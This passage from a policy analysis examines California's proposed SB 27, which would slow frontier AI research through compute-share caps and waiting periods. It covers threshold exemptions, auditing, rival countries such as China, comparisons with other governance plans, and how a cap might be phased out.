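| 18 months | 13% | 8% |
| 24 months | 7% | 4% |

A single delay suits a task of known length, such as placing auditors in every company or negotiating a stricter rule. It suits alignment research less well, because nobody knows how long that will take. A regulator that needs an open-ended slowdown has to reduce the growth of research compute, not just its level.

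A share cap can slow research in the long run if the permitted percentage falls every year. If total compute triples yearly and the permitted share halves, research compute grows 1.5-fold a year, and in the long run methods improve at about 37% of their old rate. A cap that began at 22% would be 11% after one year and 5.5% after two. By then the cap would be smaller than an audit's possible error of six percentage points, so the regulator would need better audits or a different limit. A hard cap on the number of research chips would at least avoid dividing one uncertain total by another.

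### What SB 27 would do

State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sponsors it with the advocacy groups Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. The legislature has not yet considered the bill, and its session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

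The bill would impose a share cap and a waiting period from 1 April 2027. According to Lifland and colleagues, both apply to a "very large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and has spent over $1 billion on frontier research and development, including compute and staff pay, in the past 12 months. Anthropic is far above the spending threshold. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it for research and development (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Companies the size of MiniMax or Z.ai, which each spent less than $220 million a year on research compute, would probably fall below the threshold.

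The share cap covers training, experiments and the running of AI agents, so a company could not escape it by replacing experiments with agents. The waiting period starts when a developer last changes a model's weights. Until it ends, the developer may train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security, but may not use it to automate frontier research or use its output to materially improve how the developer designs or trains frontier models. Each new round of training restarts the waiting period for the new version, while the period for a saved copy of the earlier version would presumably continue.

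From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could also limit the rate of AI progress in other ways or require a minimum share of compute for safety. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. Developers would publish monthly "frontier visibility reports" on their models' capabilities and compute use. The reports would include staff surveys on how much AI speeds up their work, which could help a regulator judge whether labour is still scarce.

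The bill does not yet specify the percentage for the cap or the length of the wait, the two numbers that determine how much it would slow research. Lifland and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, hope it might gain "quite optimistically, a year or so".

In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the bill. A year earlier he would not have endorsed one like it, because he feared officials would apply it poorly or too aggressively, but he now thinks waiting is more dangerous. He also reports that Roon, an OpenAI employee, likes other parts of the bill but worries about capping research as a fraction of compute. Another California bill, SB 11, would go further and impose a moratorium, which KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes as temporary and aimed at self-improving AI.

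### Filling in the blanks

To choose a percentage, legislators need to know how much compute research uses now. Downing reports from Anthropic's share prospectus that less than a third of the company's compute bill went to serving customers, so the 66% research share used as an example in Dean and Larsen seems realistic. If compute triples every year, a 12-month delay would require a cap of 22%, a third of that share. If auditors might miss research that uses six percentage points of compute, the written limit should be 16%.

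A uniform percentage cap delays some companies more than others. Under a 22% cap, a company whose research share started at 66% would be delayed by a year, while one that started at 50% would be delayed by nine months. The legislature could equalise the delays by ordering every company to cut its research share by the same factor. But that would reward companies for labelling as much work as possible "research" before the baseline month, so a uniform percentage is probably the better rule, although it is less fair.

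If companies know the start date months in advance, they could use the time before April to finish large training runs and generate data for later use. An early start limits this, but Lifland and colleagues already call 1 April very fast by legislative standards, and they still fear it may be too late. One member of their group has a median forecast of May 2027 for an AI that matches the best human AI researchers, and the others' medians fall later that year.

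The legislature could start from Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days or from the nine months that Lifland and colleagues suggested in August. The bill's exemption for smaller models affects the longer period much more.

### The exemption for smaller models

Lifland and colleagues think one of the bill's two main weaknesses is that both mechanisms exempt models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

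How much the exemption weakens the waiting period depends on how quickly a new small model can match an old large one. If the old model used C operations and methods improve E-fold a year, this takes

ln(C / 10²⁵) / ln E years

Making the wait longer than this has no further effect, because a company would do better to use a new exempt model than an old covered one.

| Training compute of the older model | Methods improve tenfold a year | Methods improve a hundredfold a year |
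|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.7 months | 2.9 months |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 12 months | 6 months |
| 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP (GPT-6 Astra) | 24 months | 12 months |

The last column shows the results if AI has doubled the speed of work on methods, the low end of Cotra's estimate for 2026. A 90-day wait would then remain almost fully effective in every row, but a nine-month wait would shrink to six months for a company whose best older model used 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, so the exemption could matter a lot for Anthropic. It matters less for OpenAI, at least while its best models are as large as GPT-6 Astra. The calculation also assumes that new methods help small models as much as large ones, which probably overstates the benefit to small models.

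The share cap could lose even more of its effect. Barnett projected that the median compute-using innovation of 2028 will need 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the bill's threshold. If experiments on models below the threshold don't count towards the cap, a company could do most of its work on new methods outside it. The $1 billion test also counts only spending on research with models above the threshold, so a company might restructure its work so that the law no longer covers it.

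Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. A regulator could still ignore very small experiments, as Westover and Sheffield suggest, by limiting a company's total exempt compute instead of the size of each model. The compute used in ten thousand small experiments would then be added together and counted against that limit.

### Checking and punishing

SB 27 requires independent verification of the monthly reports only from October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins. Until then the regulator has no power to audit companies itself. A share cap produces most of its delay in the first year, so by the time of the first outside check, the cap would already have produced most of its delay or failed to do so.

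The bill measures compute in operations and lets each developer choose how to count them. Suppose a company has 50 chips of an older type and 50 of a newer type, and counts each newer chip as two older ones. If the two types are about equally good for its experiments, it can run its research on 20 older chips and report a research share of 13%. The same work on 20 newer chips would count as 27%. Lifland and colleagues note that developers with a wider mix of chips have more room to lower their reported share this way.

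Research that a start-up does with a developer's newest model would escape the share cap as well as the waiting period, because the start-up's compute would not count towards the developer's total.

The attorney general could seek court orders and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, or a percentage of worldwide revenue, also left blank in the bill, if that is higher. For a single violation lasting a quarter, the fixed amount would be about $92 million, or roughly 2% of Anthropic's average quarterly compute bill in the first half of 2026. Whether the fine is a deterrent will therefore depend on the percentage.

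It would make sense to start audits on the day the cap takes effect, even if the first ones are crude, because a precise audit in late 2028 would be much less useful. Early mistakes would also show where the definitions need work.

### Why a fixed threshold weakens

The 10²⁵ threshold in SB 27 would become less suitable every year even if no company tried to avoid it. In *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) points out that a limit on training compute works only while dangerous models need large clusters that inspectors can monitor and models trained below the limit are harmless. Better methods make both conditions less likely to hold.

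Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table shows how this would affect a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Yearly improvement | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP matches today's GPT-6 Astra | Threshold needed after three years to hold capability constant | Time for eight H100s to perform that many operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.1 years | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.9 years |
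| Tenfold | 2.0 years | 10²² | 48 days |
| Sixtyfold | 1.1 years | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 5 hours |

Eight H100s would need about 130 years to perform 10²⁵ operations today, so inspectors can enforce that limit by watching only large data centres. After three years of tenfold annual progress, eight chips could reach the same capability in seven weeks. Inspectors would then have to find anyone running that few chips for that long, and Scher knows of no reliable way to do so. The compute needed may fall more slowly than the table suggests, because some of the best methods help much less in small runs.

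Legislators are already adjusting their thresholds. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, while existing laws in California and New York use 10²⁶. AB 1, a companion to SB 27, would strengthen California's existing safety law and lower its threshold to 10²⁵. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability tenfold each year, that change would offset one year of progress.

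A regulator who wants a threshold to last therefore has to slow research on methods too. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. If a ban slowed progress in methods to between 3% and 16% of its old speed, the range implied by Scher's informal estimate, tenfold progress would become 1.07- to 1.45-fold at first. The threshold would then need only small yearly adjustments.

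Waiting also makes some limits impossible. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it. Once a company has trained a dangerous model, inspectors must watch small clusters as well as large ones, and rival governments could not confirm that the company had deleted every copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett regards new methods and dangerous models as almost impossible to undo, and he advises governments to act early because they may not recognise their last chance for restraint.

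### Three wider plans

SB 27 restricts research inputs within one state's jurisdiction, while Amodei's principles for legislation rely more on judging each model. His five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit is a waiting period, and pacing the frontier lets the government block models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities. He wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret.

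In 2025, Scher and colleagues drafted an international agreement that would limit chips, training and research together. In Barnett's summary, governments would ban training runs above a set number of operations and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips from the factory, restrict research that makes the threshold less effective, and let other countries verify all of this. People could keep using existing models.

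| | SB 27 | Amodei's principles | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limits | Research's share of compute; early use of new models in research | Early use of new models in research; models judged too dangerous | Training runs, AI chips and capability research |
| Who applies them | State officials | National government and a qualified agency | Participating governments, checking each other |
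| Hardest requirement | Classifying compute | Judging whether a model is safe | Finding hidden chips and secret research |
| Likely use | A delay of months, perhaps a year | Holding back particular models | A halt lasting years |

The choice among the three plans depends on how much time is necessary. If a few months would let companies fix known problems, Amodei's rules may be enough. If a year is necessary, a share cap is more direct, because it doesn't require officials to prove that a particular model is dangerous. A much longer slowdown would require something like the draft agreement, since a threshold weakens unless research is also limited, and a country that slows down alone may lose its lead. The agreement is also by far the most intrusive plan, and no regulator could introduce it alone.

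A federal law might stop SB 27 from taking effect. Newsweek reports that a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody has formally introduced it. Amodei, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that any federal law should set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by not taking reasonable care, even when they have complied with AI legislation. Liability can discourage a careless release, but it doesn't help a regulator set the speed of research.

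### If rivals do not slow down

The most common objection to any of these limits is that rivals, above all China, would overtake the companies that obeyed them. Parrack replies that America's real advantage is its compute, which is about nine times China's, rather than its lead of a few months in research. In his example, if China used half its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for running AI, since (9 − 0.5) / 0.5 is 17. If four American companies each matched China's research compute separately, the ratio would still be 14.

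The margin is much smaller between individual companies. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. If the Chinese company uses 66% of its compute for research, the American company can match it with 19%. A 22% cap would therefore keep the American company slightly ahead, but a 15% cap would leave it with a fifth less research compute than its rival. Under the 15% cap, if both companies relied only on their own discoveries and grew equally fast, the American company would eventually be about two and a half months behind. A legislature worried about China therefore has a reason to keep the cap near 20%, or to let American companies share their safety-related results.

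Whether China would catch up depends mostly on how much of its progress comes from copying. Chinese companies trail by only about half as long as you would expect from their shortage of compute. If learning from American models explains the difference, slower American progress would also slow Chinese progress. If Chinese companies have instead used their chips better, the United States could lose its lead by delaying a year.

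Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow progress much overall. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and he thinks a steadier pace could avoid such setbacks. This is possible, but a compute cap does not by itself make a company more careful, and nobody has measured how many of these setbacks came from haste. His argument about security is stronger. A lead helps little if another country can steal the weights, and American companies are not on course to protect them from a determined government. A slowdown gives the companies time to improve their security.

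Lifland would pause research and negotiate with China. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing, and try to slow China down too. Amodei also wants to restrain China, and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei asks Congress to pass three export control bills, including the AI Overwatch Act.

An advantage of a share cap over a hardware cap is that companies keep buying chips, so a government could let them return to research quickly if a rival came close. The overhang that makes ending a cap dangerous would then help protect against being overtaken. It would also make the cap easier to abandon on a false alarm, so the law should specify what evidence of foreign progress would justify raising the limit.

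### Benefits, power and safety research

Slower research delays the benefits of better models as well as the dangers. Amodei gives medicine as his reason for entering the field, and if a cap works for a year, some treatments may come a year later. SB 27 reduces this delay because companies may still sell every model they finish, including during the waiting period. A moratorium on using AI to improve AI might do the same, depending on its wording, but a ban on releasing models would not. The remaining delay comes from models that companies would have built sooner without the cap. A regulator can reasonably accept that delay if they think those models carry a large risk of catastrophe, but should not impose a strict cap if they think the risk is tiny.

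Limits could also concentrate power, either in a few companies or in the government. A share cap preserves the existing order among companies. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, a 15% cap would have left OpenAI with research compute equal to 261,000 H100s and SpaceXAI with 92,000. A uniform hardware cap would have narrowed that gap. Mowshowitz expects critics to call the California bills a gift to the largest companies, and he answers that the bills' main restrictions apply only to those companies. The $1 billion test leaves smaller developers free to catch up, though they may lack the chips.

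Stricter limits give governments more power. SB 27 mainly requires officials to check how companies use their compute. The draft agreement would require governments to locate chips in other countries, possibly including those at military sites, and to stop certain research. Barnett describes one possible method, which is to track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. If a compute cap can provide the necessary delay, a regulator has a strong reason not to ask for such powers. SB 27 still gives the emergency office wide discretion over further limits, so the office's duty to publish findings and consider milder options is worth keeping.

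Safety research may slow down too, because it uses many of the same methods, models and chips. The waiting period in SB 27 handles this well, because safety teams can use a new model at once while capability teams wait. If AI labour doubles every six months and the wait is 90 days, each AI assistant on the safety side would do about 1.4 times as much work as one on the capability side. The share cap is harder to get right, because a company may respond by cancelling experiments that serve both safety and capabilities. The emergency office's power to require a minimum share for safety could prevent the worst cuts, but only if auditors can recognise safety work. Slower capability research also means weaker AI assistants for later safety work, which offsets some of the time gained.

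### Revising and ending a limit

A share cap adjusts automatically when companies buy more chips, but a regulator must regularly revise an operations threshold. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, already requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers (Morrison Foerster, 2025). If methods improve tenfold a year, a threshold would be nearly ten times too loose just before each annual review. With quarterly reviews, it would never be more than about 1.8 times too loose.

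Annual recommendations also take effect only if the legislature acts on them. A law could instead lower the threshold automatically by a stated factor each quarter and let the regulator change the factor when new measurements arrive. If the legislature then failed to agree, the limit would keep tightening rather than weaken.

The regulator should revise which limit it uses as well as how strict that limit is. If staff surveys and trials inside companies show that agents can replace experiments, lengthening the waiting period becomes more valuable than lowering the share of compute allowed for experiments. If they show that compute remains the bottleneck, the regulator should rely mainly on the share cap. If there is evidence that companies have moved research to exempt models or outside partners, the regulator should widen coverage, since a lower percentage would restrict only the work they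 still report.

Ending a cap in one step would let capability research jump from 15% of compute to 66%. The regulator could instead let the share rise by two thirds each year, from 15% to 25%, then 42%, returning to 66% shortly before the end of the third year. If total compute triples yearly, research compute would grow fivefold a year during the increase, faster than before the cap but without a sudden 4.4-fold jump. The regulator might have to raise the share faster if a rival makes progress, and might be justified in raising it more slowly after a serious accident.

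Setting an end date for a cap makes the law easier to pass, but it also gives companies a reason to stockpile data and ideas until then. Tying the end to a safety milestone avoids a fixed date, but no one has yet described a milestone that would convince most experts. A workable compromise is to start raising the cap in steps on a fixed date, with each step depending on an outside audit of the one before.
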